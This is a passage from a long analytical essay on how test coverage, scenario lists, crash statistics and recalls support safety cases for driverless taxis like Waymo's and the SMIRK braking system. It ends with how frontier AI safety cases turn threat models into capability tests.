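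The planted faults may differ from real ones, and few of the test sets had very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared test sets from many projects and found that the share of statements run was the best predictor of fault detection among the measures it examined. The two results are compatible, because a project that tests 90% of its code probably tests better than one that tests 20%, but coverage still may not show which of two equally large test sets for one program is better.

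Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later proposed assessing how representative a set of test goals is for a given fault. This assessment seems right for a taxi company too, because a set of scenarios that covers every road type may be very good at exposing lane-keeping errors but nearly useless for exposing a failure to recognise people carrying mattresses.

### Neuron coverage

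Code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because every image runs through much the same code and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates above some threshold. A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7% of the neurons in one network and 83.6% in another, which suggested that testers should look for inputs that activate the remaining neurons.

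In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set. They modified existing attack algorithms, which alter inputs to make a network err, by adding a term that rewarded activating more varied neurons. Test sets with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs and spread the network's answers less evenly. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier study that also found coverage-driven testing less effective than an alternative.

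A likely reason is that a network's mistake usually comes from many weights acting together, so all the neurons involved may have been active in earlier tests that the network passed. In ordinary code, by contrast, a fault can sit on a single line, and a test that never runs that line can't reveal it.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes of these criteria. The methods that raised coverage also searched for inputs that fool the network, and the paper's preliminary experiments suggest that this search, rather than the increase in coverage, exposed the faults. A company that reports high coverage and many failures should therefore check which of its methods found the failures.

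### Subgroups hidden inside a class

Classes that people name can also hide failures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) studied networks that diagnose disease from medical images in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One label in such datasets can include several visually different groups of patients. A network might do well on a label overall because it recognises the tube that doctors insert to treat a condition, but do badly on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

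They looked for such groups in three ways: by having people add more detailed labels, by searching the network's errors for patterns, and by having an algorithm group similar images. Performance on clinically important subgroups differed by up to 20%.

An average can hide a gap that large. If one pedestrian in 20 is carrying something bulky, and a network recognises 78% of those pedestrians and 98% of the others, it recognises 97% overall. A safety case that treats "pedestrian" as one class would report only the 97%.

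### Experiments on driving systems

Li and colleagues tested the premise directly on eight open autopilots in simulation. Four were modular, with separate parts for tasks such as planning, and four were end-to-end. In each test, the autopilot had to cross or merge into the path of an approaching vehicle that had priority, with a stationary vehicle further along its own route. The researchers estimated the tightest gaps each vehicle could safely use, based on its acceleration and braking, then tested around those values. Widening either gap makes the task easier, so an autopilot that passes a hard case should pass all the easier ones.

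Five of the eight autopilots failed easier cases after passing harder ones. All four end-to-end autopilots did so, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the affected types of scenario, as did one modular autopilot, Apollo, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. For these five systems, passing one severe cut-in test doesn't show that the system would pass all the milder ones.

The other experiment started tests partway through manoeuvres that the autopilot had already completed safely. The modular Carla autopilot safely crossed a junction from a starting speed of 5 metres per second. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second, and the approaching vehicle was 20.75 metres from the conflict point. When the researchers started a new test from that same state, the autopilot accelerated less and the vehicles collided. Seven of the eight autopilots were also inconsistent when braking. Apollo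 needed 26 more metres to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30.

Learned components are therefore not the only cause of the problem. A description that lists positions and speeds can leave out something that affects behaviour, such as what the autopilot was doing a moment earlier, so the system may behave differently in two scenarios that look identical in the catalogue. These were open autopilots, and commercial systems may be more consistent, but a company that relies on scenario classes should have to show that its system is.

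The study examined consistency, not whether test sets with higher coverage expose more failures. A driving version of Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment would build many scenario sets of equal size but different coverage, run them all on one system, and count the distinct failures each set exposed. Repeated failures would have to be counted once because, as Li and colleagues report, one test generator produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four of them were different cases.

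Some newer coverage measures would be awkward to use in such an experiment. *WM-Cov* (2026), which is about testing in world-model simulators, combines coverage of single dimensions with coverage of pairs:

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

The weights *w* determine how much each dimension counts, and α sets the balance between single dimensions and pairs. The dimensions include the ODD, the interaction between road users, the level of risk and the type of failure. Because type of failure is a dimension, exposing a new type automatically raises the score. The score is useful for summarising what a round of testing has found, but any correlation between it and the failures found would partly result from how it is defined.

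People who test driving systems for a living also lack a good measure. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 30% of participants named the lack of comprehensive test criteria as a problem. One practitioner pointed out that a system can achieve a low collision rate in tests by constantly braking hard, which may cause rear-end collisions on the road. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that participants from several companies keep adding scenarios from road data and generators, but none described an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

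### A complete safety case for a learned component

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software and 185 GB of data, so outsiders can check how the argument treats its classes.

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. If it doesn't, SMIRK doesn't brake. This is meant to prevent braking for things that aren't people, since a driver has almost no chance to counteract a sudden unnecessary stop.

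The ODD is about as simple as possible. It covers driving at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight on single-lane rural roads with clear markings. There is no other traffic, no dirt on the sensors and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The SMIRK team sorted its data requirements under four headings.

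| Heading | What it asks | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the intended use? | Every image shows a road in the ODD from the car's viewpoint |
| Completeness | Do the data span the conditions? | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balance | Are there enough examples of each kind? | The data represent men, women and children |
| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels right? | The box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large |

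ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, appeared in 2024, after SMIRK. It likewise calls for developers to derive data requirements from safety requirements and check the data against them.

Under AMLAS, "completeness" is closer to what scenario testers call coverage, because it compares the data with an existing list. Borg and colleagues took their list of pedestrians from the simulator's object catalogue, which had eight suitable human figures. A dataset containing all eight meets the completeness requirement, although none of the figures uses a wheelchair or carries a mattress.

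The reviewers of the requirements documents first worked separately, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems remained. If two reviewers each find 20 problems and ten are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The reviewers have found 30 different problems between them, so an estimated ten remain undiscovered. Few other methods can estimate how many problems experts have missed. The estimate will be too low if reviewers tend to notice the same things.

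Each figure went through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The developers trained the network on three figures and kept three others (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final check by a separate team. This split tests generalisation within the class "pedestrian", and the network did well. The training data contained no child figure, yet SMIRK missed the child in only 0.6% of the images within 80 metres.

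The table shows the main results of the final check.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

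Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. That conclusion is doubtful for the last row of the results table, which allows failure in 3% of sequences, because the written requirement is success in 99%. SMIRK with its monitor meets only the looser threshold.

The monitor was necessary to meet the limit on false detections, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The safety case reports results for men, women and children, but the final check used only one figure for each group. Most of the added misses were of the construction worker, who was missed 54 times without the monitor and 2,600 times with it. Misses of the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87.

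All the added misses were within 50 metres. If each figure appears in a third of the pedestrian images at that range, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of the images showing that figure. That is above the 7% limit, which SMIRK met only on average. The monitor was trained on three figures in ordinary or business clothes, so it probably classed the worker as unlike its training data. Borg and colleagues had singled out children as the most troublesome group.

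Testing the complete system did not reveal this. The team had 2,430 combinations of conditions for pedestrians and chose 25 that covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK began braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and in four additional tests with slightly altered numbers. Eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 30%, even if the tests were independent.

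SMIRK also did badly with pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, missing 22% of them with the monitor on. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 images showed such pedestrians, so they hardly affected the overall figures.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated scenes contained only scripted objects, so the network had little practice at telling people from other things. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. The team also hasn't systematically analysed how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle, where they expect the work on data and deployment to change the most.

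### What the remedies leave unproved

One remedy is to use finer classes. A separate limit for construction workers would have exposed SMIRK's problem, but someone would first have had to think that they might need one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), on medical imaging, warns that failures don't always follow the categories developers have recorded. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* found that inputs that fool a network were spread throughout even a finely divided space, while natural examples were very sparse. A small class can therefore still contain both successes and failures.

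Testers can also run many cases within each class. If they draw 300 at random and the system passes them all, the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate in that class below about 1%. But if the system always fails on a subgroup that makes up one in 1,000 cases in the class, 300 draws have a 26% chance of including it. The cases must also vary in the features that affect whether the system fails. SMIRK's final check used 69,301 images for the child group, but they all showed the same child, so they are strong evidence of how the system performs at different distances and angles but weak evidence of how it performs with other children.

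Researchers can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which autopilots passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map. Such tests need no exposure figures, and a single inconsistency shows that the class isn't uniform. A system that passes may still be sensitive to a change nobody tried.

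Li and colleagues would prefer developers to design autopilots so that the premise holds. If a vehicle always brakes at a constant rate *b*, its speed *v*′ after braking over a distance *x* from speed *v* follows

v′² = v² − 2bx

A vehicle braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 63 metres to stop from 27.5 metres per second, whether it began braking at that speed or at 30. If the vehicle is guaranteed to brake this consistently, testers can cover a range of speeds with a few tests. The guarantee applies only to vehicle control, so it doesn't help if the camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how to guarantee such consistency by design in an end-to-end system.

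A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs while the vehicle is driving, so nobody has to list them in advance. SMIRK's monitor rejected every cube and pyramid in the final check, but that is poor evidence that it would reject the strange objects on real roads. The monitor was too unreliable to use within 10 metres. It also can't catch the network's mistakes on images that look familiar.

The vehicle's response to an alarm matters as much as the detection. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver when an object looks unfamiliar, and it keeps ignoring an object once it has rejected it. A person carrying a mattress could easily look unfamiliar. A driverless taxi with the same rule might correctly detect that the person was unfamiliar and therefore not brake.

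## Evidence from crashes and vehicles in service

SMIRK drove only in a simulator, so its safety case can't show how often its monitor would reject someone on a real road. A self-driving taxi company can learn more, because records of crashes by human drivers show which situations have hurt people, and engineers can test the taxis in those situations before launch. Once the taxis are in service, their own crashes and mistakes show which situations the scenario list left out and which listed ones the taxis handle badly.

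### Testing against human crashes

NHTSA keeps national crash databases, including one of fatal crashes. A tester can sort the records by crash type, such as a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, and check that every type is on the scenario list. But the police reports behind these records contain little about how the vehicles moved before impact, and many crashes go unreported. Testers therefore also use naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record ordinary people's driving, including near-crashes. These studies supply realistic values for speeds and braking.

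For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) rebuilt in simulation fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. In each simulation, Waymo's software replaced one human driver, either the initiator, whose surprising action began the conflict, or the responder, who had to react to it.

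Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the initiator and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder and avoided 32 crashes (82%).

The perfect score shows only that the software doesn't make the mistakes particular humans made, though avoiding them is a real benefit. For example, one of the human initiators was speeding and ran a red light, and software that obeys speed limits and signals won't repeat that crash. The responder's task is the harder test, but 39 crashes is a small sample. Even if future crashes resemble these, the true figure could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths.

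### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger set of tests for the responder's role. Waymo's engineers start with a structured language for describing conflicts, which covers road users, their positions and manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features. They remove combinations that the ODD excludes or that can't produce a conflict, and add factors such as low sun or a hidden pedestrian. Then they compare the result with crash databases, near-crash recordings and data from Waymo's own vehicles.

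The software has to do at least as well as a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model represents a sober person who is already looking at the danger, which no human driver always is. Scenarios where NIEON avoids a collision easily, or can't avoid one at all, do little to separate good software from bad, so the engineers collect few of them. They also run the model with several reaction times. If a group of scenarios doesn't show a measurable difference in collision rates between the faster and slower versions, they add more scenarios to it.

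Before Waymo launched in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. The software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. Judging each group separately prevents good results with cut-ins from masking bad results with cyclists. A group's overall result can still mask poor results in a subgroup, as SMIRK's averages masked those for the construction worker.

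Kusano and colleagues call the set representative of the conflicts that the vehicle might reasonably encounter. They don't assign frequencies to the scenarios, so the set is representative in the "Noah's Ark" sense, and one can't calculate a crash rate from the results.

Kusano and colleagues also checked the list against test drives. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the software would have done if the driver hadn't. The team reviewed 419 such simulations that ended in a collision with the software as responder, and 106 of them (25%) matched no scenario on the list. In 46 of the 106, another vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a novel way. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases.

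This is some of the most direct published evidence on whether a scenario list is complete. Waymo had built its list from crash records, expert analysis and over ten years of road testing, but the list still lacked a quarter of these events. It probably missed a far smaller share of ordinary encounters, because developers had already worked on the listed conflicts and the software would be less likely to fail in them.

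### What human crashes leave out

Human crash records contain the situations that human drivers handle badly. They rarely include situations that people handle easily but a machine might not, such as a flooded lane or a firefighter waving traffic back.

The collision avoidance tests have a similar bias. They exclude failures such as a broken sensor, and they cover only conflicts that another road user starts. NIEON takes over from Waymo's software when the conflict begins, so if the software approaches a junction too fast, NIEON starts at the same speed and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Leaving out most of the easy scenarios makes sense for comparing evasive manoeuvres, but it also removes situations that only a machine would handle badly.

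*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes simulated deployments, which Waymo uses to estimate how often its software would have crashed over many miles of driving. In one variant, a person supervises the vehicle on public roads, and engineers simulate only the moments when the supervisor took control. Mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice are therefore left out of the simulation.

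The avoidance tests also do not cover the risk that the car behind may hit the taxi when it brakes well. Kusano and colleagues exclude such secondary conflicts because including them would require predicting what other drivers do.

### How often driverless taxis crash

Vehicles in service meet situations at their natural frequency, so their crash rate can be measured without a scenario list or exposure model. The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report crashes that most people would consider too minor to report to the police, so the researchers first removed those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported.

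That left 64 driverless crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64, the 95% interval for this reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026. It uses methods from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The intervals below account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

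| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These differences are large, and chance can't explain them. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. The two figures are close, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of its advantage over drivers overall.

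Deaths are still too rare to draw conclusions from. Waymo includes them in the serious category but doesn't report them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would be slightly too few, even without a single death. Results for a single city can be just as inconclusive. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which it lists as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Taxis as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

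The benchmark also has gaps. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its taxis drive, but not for the time of day. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its taxis have driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. The figures combine years of driving with different software versions.

The mix of crashes has changed as well. Collisions from behind make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and about half of Waymo's, although Waymo's rate of such collisions is 48% lower. Waymo's figures don't separate crashes in which the taxi hit someone from those in which someone hit the taxi, so they can't show whether sudden braking contributes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix across all companies that report driverless crashes. This requires no mileage figures, which only Waymo volunteers, but it can't show whether any company's taxis crash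 less often than human drivers.

### Incidents as tests of a scenario list

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a specific weakness that hasn't yet caused enough crashes to affect the total. Individual incidents can show whether such a weakness involved a scenario on the company's list. Companies rarely publish their lists, but if the software has a rule for a situation, somebody must have thought of it.

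In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The vehicle's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Federal investigators found that the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and that its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This scenario was not listed, although it is common and an analyst could have identified it without recorded driving data.

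The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco in October 2023 involved a much rarer combination. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software wrongly treated the impact as a collision with the taxi's side and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so the danger would have been visible only in a scenario that combined it with a person under the car.

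**Stopped school buses.** Waymo's taxis had rules for school buses, and in autumn 2025 they stopped for them as intended but sometimes drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the taxis predict other road users' behaviour. A waiting taxi could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and a separate rule against blocking priority vehicles then made it move. Waymo had listed this situation, and each rule was reasonable on its own, but the taxis still mishandled it. A test that ended when the taxi stopped would have missed the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November.

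In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, an automated taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by America's transport accident investigators, the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the taxi drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A scenario that tests only the vehicle can't include this failure, which is a good reason for the EU's requirement that scenarios include failures of remote help.

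Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Fixing one cause therefore didn't make the whole class of scenarios safe. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was several times longer than the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the update.

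On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had planned for dark signals, which its taxis treat as four-way stops, and the taxis crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a taxi sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the answer. From about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than usual and answers took longer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that its taxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though not all of them were at dark signals. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

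As a hypothetical example, suppose that assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. After half an hour, 300 taxis are waiting, and the next one to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. Each taxi has met a listed situation, and the rare event is that many met it at the same time. A list that describes one vehicle at a time could therefore cover dark signals completely and still miss this event.

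The stops also blocked other vehicles, a kind of harm that crash rates don't measure. At a city hearing covered by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary taxis. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of taxis blocking roads after an earthquake.

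**Floods and roadworks.** Two more recalls followed in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty taxi detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove in. The taxi detected the hazard but didn't respond correctly. The template for truck safety arguments had a similar gap, since it lacked the claim that recognition leads to action. The same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD by stopping operations at times and places with a high risk of such floods while it worked on a permanent fix.

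The roadworks recall is stronger evidence against relying on a list. PEGASUS had a separate layer for temporary changes to the road, so any analyst using its method would have considered roadworks. Yet Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which taxis drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the taxis' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven taxis near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and changed the software.

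In most of these incidents, the company had listed the situation or could easily have done so. This suggests that adding scenario classes would have prevented only some of them, although the incidents aren't a random sample, because regulators and journalists notice some failures more than others. In the school bus and roadworks cases, the companies needed more varied tests within known classes, run for longer and with other rules active.

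### Counting surprises after release

A company can count surprises in service, meaning events that fit no scenario class on its list or in which the vehicle behaves differently than the safety case predicts. The UN rules emphasize in-service monitoring, and measuring the rate of surprises would make that monitoring a source of evidence about the list.

Suppose a company records 40 surprises in its first ten million miles, 20 in the next ten million and ten in the ten million after that. If the software, the streets and the way of counting haven't changed much, the company has probably already met most of the common surprises. The latest rate is about one per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.8. At that rate, a taxi fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet about four surprises a week. If the fleet's mileage grows faster than the rate falls, the public will see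 more surprises each year.

The rate can also fall for bad reasons, such as the company moving its taxis to easier streets or widening its classes until nearly everything fits one. A heavy tail of rare causes can keep the rate from falling much further, however many causes the engineers fix.

Someone also has to notice each surprise. If a taxi wrongly classifies a school bus as inactive, its software has no basis for flagging its own behaviour. Waymo's monitoring found the first known school bus incident, on 22 September 2025, but the Austin school district had cameras on its buses and kept its own count. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district listed 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that updates would fix the problem. The overlap between two such counts can be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both, as with SMIRK's reviewers.

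A company's surprise rate from one city no longer applies when it expands to another. Before Waymo's launch in San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely there as around Chandler. Scooters and skateboards passing close and fast were 17 times as common in the new areas. A surprise that requires a crowd might occur once in 100 million miles in the suburb and once in 2 million in the city. After 10 million suburban miles, the company would have a 90% chance of not having seen it.

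Waymo carried over the core scenarios from Chandler and added new ones where the driving data showed a gap, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. The surprise rate in a new city should therefore start lower than it did in the first, but the company still has to measure it there. An authority should ask for the rate and the number of miles driven in each city.

In its January 2026 filing, Waymo argued that California shouldn't require a new attestation when an established operator modifies its ODD. The attestation was originally meant to ensure that a fleet had gained road experience in the state. Three months after the filing, Waymo's taxis began driving into freeway construction zones. Experience on city streets hadn't prepared them for every kind of freeway closure, so a new type of road should have its own driving record, just as a new city should.

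American regulators couldn't calculate surprise rates from the data they now collect, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Who bears the risk of discovery

Monitoring vehicles in service finds hazards by exposing members of the public to them. The Voice of San Francisco's account of the city's hearing on the power cut includes a complaint about "beta testing this grand experiment". Passengers choose to get into the taxi, but children boarding a school bus and people waiting for a fire engine don't choose to take part.

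Waymo replies that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. It cites a RAND study that modelled deploying vehicles slightly safer than human drivers now against deploying much safer ones years later, and found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. Waymo's record supports the argument, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Testing before launch also can't find every hazard, so a city that required a complete list could never allow the taxis to operate.

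This justifies accepting some unknown hazards, but not continuing to expose people to a known hazard that the company can easily avoid. Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the flood and stopped freeway driving until it understood the failures in construction zones, while the rest of the service continued. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed its fixes were sufficient, though later incidents showed that they weren't. A temporary pause around school buses would have given up little of the safety benefit, since the taxis could have kept driving for the rest of the day.

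Recall reports can also protect the public from the same hazard in another company's taxis. In its report on the school buses, Waymo explains the conflict between the two rules in a few paragraphs, and a competitor's engineers could quickly write a test from that explanation.

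## How frontier AI safety cases turn threat models into test tasks

A robotaxi company that missed a scenario can recall its vehicles and add a test. A frontier AI developer can respond to small failures the same way, but it can't wait for a first catastrophe to learn which tests it should have run. It also has no natural operational design domain (ODD) to start from. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually for models that so many people use in so many ways.

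Safety cases for frontier AI models usually start from harms. The developer lists outcomes that must not happen, writes a threat model for each (a step-by-step account of how the AI system could lead to that harm), and tests whether the model can perform the steps. This narrows the problem, because there are far fewer kinds of catastrophe than kinds of use. Warg's project on automated vehicles similarly classified types of collision instead of the situations that lead to them.

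In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four ways to argue that a listed outcome won't happen. The developer can argue that the AI system isn't capable of causing it (inability), that security measures and monitoring would prevent it (control), that the system reliably behaves as intended even though it could cause harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge the system safe (deference). They expected developers to move from inability towards deference as models became more capable.

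In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a safety case might have to show that a system's probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻⁷ per year. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. Developers therefore need evidence of what a model can do, and Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use limits on capabilities instead of measuring risk directly.

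### From a threat model to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. An argument of this kind expires once a model becomes capable enough, but the template is still useful for seeing how such arguments depend on the choice of tests. It has four steps:

1. The developer writes threat models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
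2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for a harmful activity that testers can't try for real. Here they are "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a random string in a computer system and the model has to find it. Each set of exercises has a threshold score, based on what a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker up, could achieve.
3. Testers measure performance on the tasks. They can let the model work alone, supervise it, or run an experiment in which people use it to help them.
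4. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the developer concludes that the model can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level. Enough such results, for enough threat models, support the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

A low score supports that claim only if the developer hasn't missed an easier route to harm, if the proxy tasks are no harder than the real activity, and if the testers saw the best the model can do.

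### Are the threat models exhaustive?

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. "Novel" means anything that isn't conventional, so every attack falls into one of the two groups. Like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the novel group makes the list complete without showing how often to expect the attacks in it.

The template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can't withdraw it.

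Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template connects the claim about novel attacks directly to evidence, with no argument in between. They are right, because the claim is that the model poses no risk of a novel attack, and good monitoring shows only that the developer would probably notice one.

Conventional attacks can be listed, but just five kinds of attacker, eight methods and five kinds of target would make 200 threat models. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

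This reverses the lift-cable argument, since it assumes that a model that fails an easy task should also fail harder ones. That works only if the model and the people who ranked the tasks find the same ones harder. Most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested failed easier cases after passing harder ones, and language models also have uneven abilities. A model might find it easier to search 100,000 lines of code for a mistake than to keep up a convincing phone conversation, while a novice criminal would find the phone call much easier. A developer should therefore also test some threat models that look hard, to check its ranking.

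Experts may also not know about some attack methods because governments keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities to fill this gap. A developer could also estimate how much its experts have missed by asking two teams to write threat models separately and comparing them, as the SMIRK team did with its reviewers.

Starting from catastrophes also leaves out smaller harms. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework covers events on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level. A developer can reasonably limit a safety case to catastrophes, but then shouldn't say the case shows that the model is safe.

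### Is each proxy task easier than the real harm?

A track test should resemble the real situation as closely as possible, but a proxy task in an inability argument only has to be no harder than causing the harm it stands for. If a model can't find a weakness that testers planted in a small program, it probably can't find one in a power station's control system. Its failure is much weaker evidence that it couldn't cause the harm if the testers deny it tools that a real attacker would have. If the task is too easy, a harmless model may exceed the threshold, and the developer will have to add safeguards it doesn't need.

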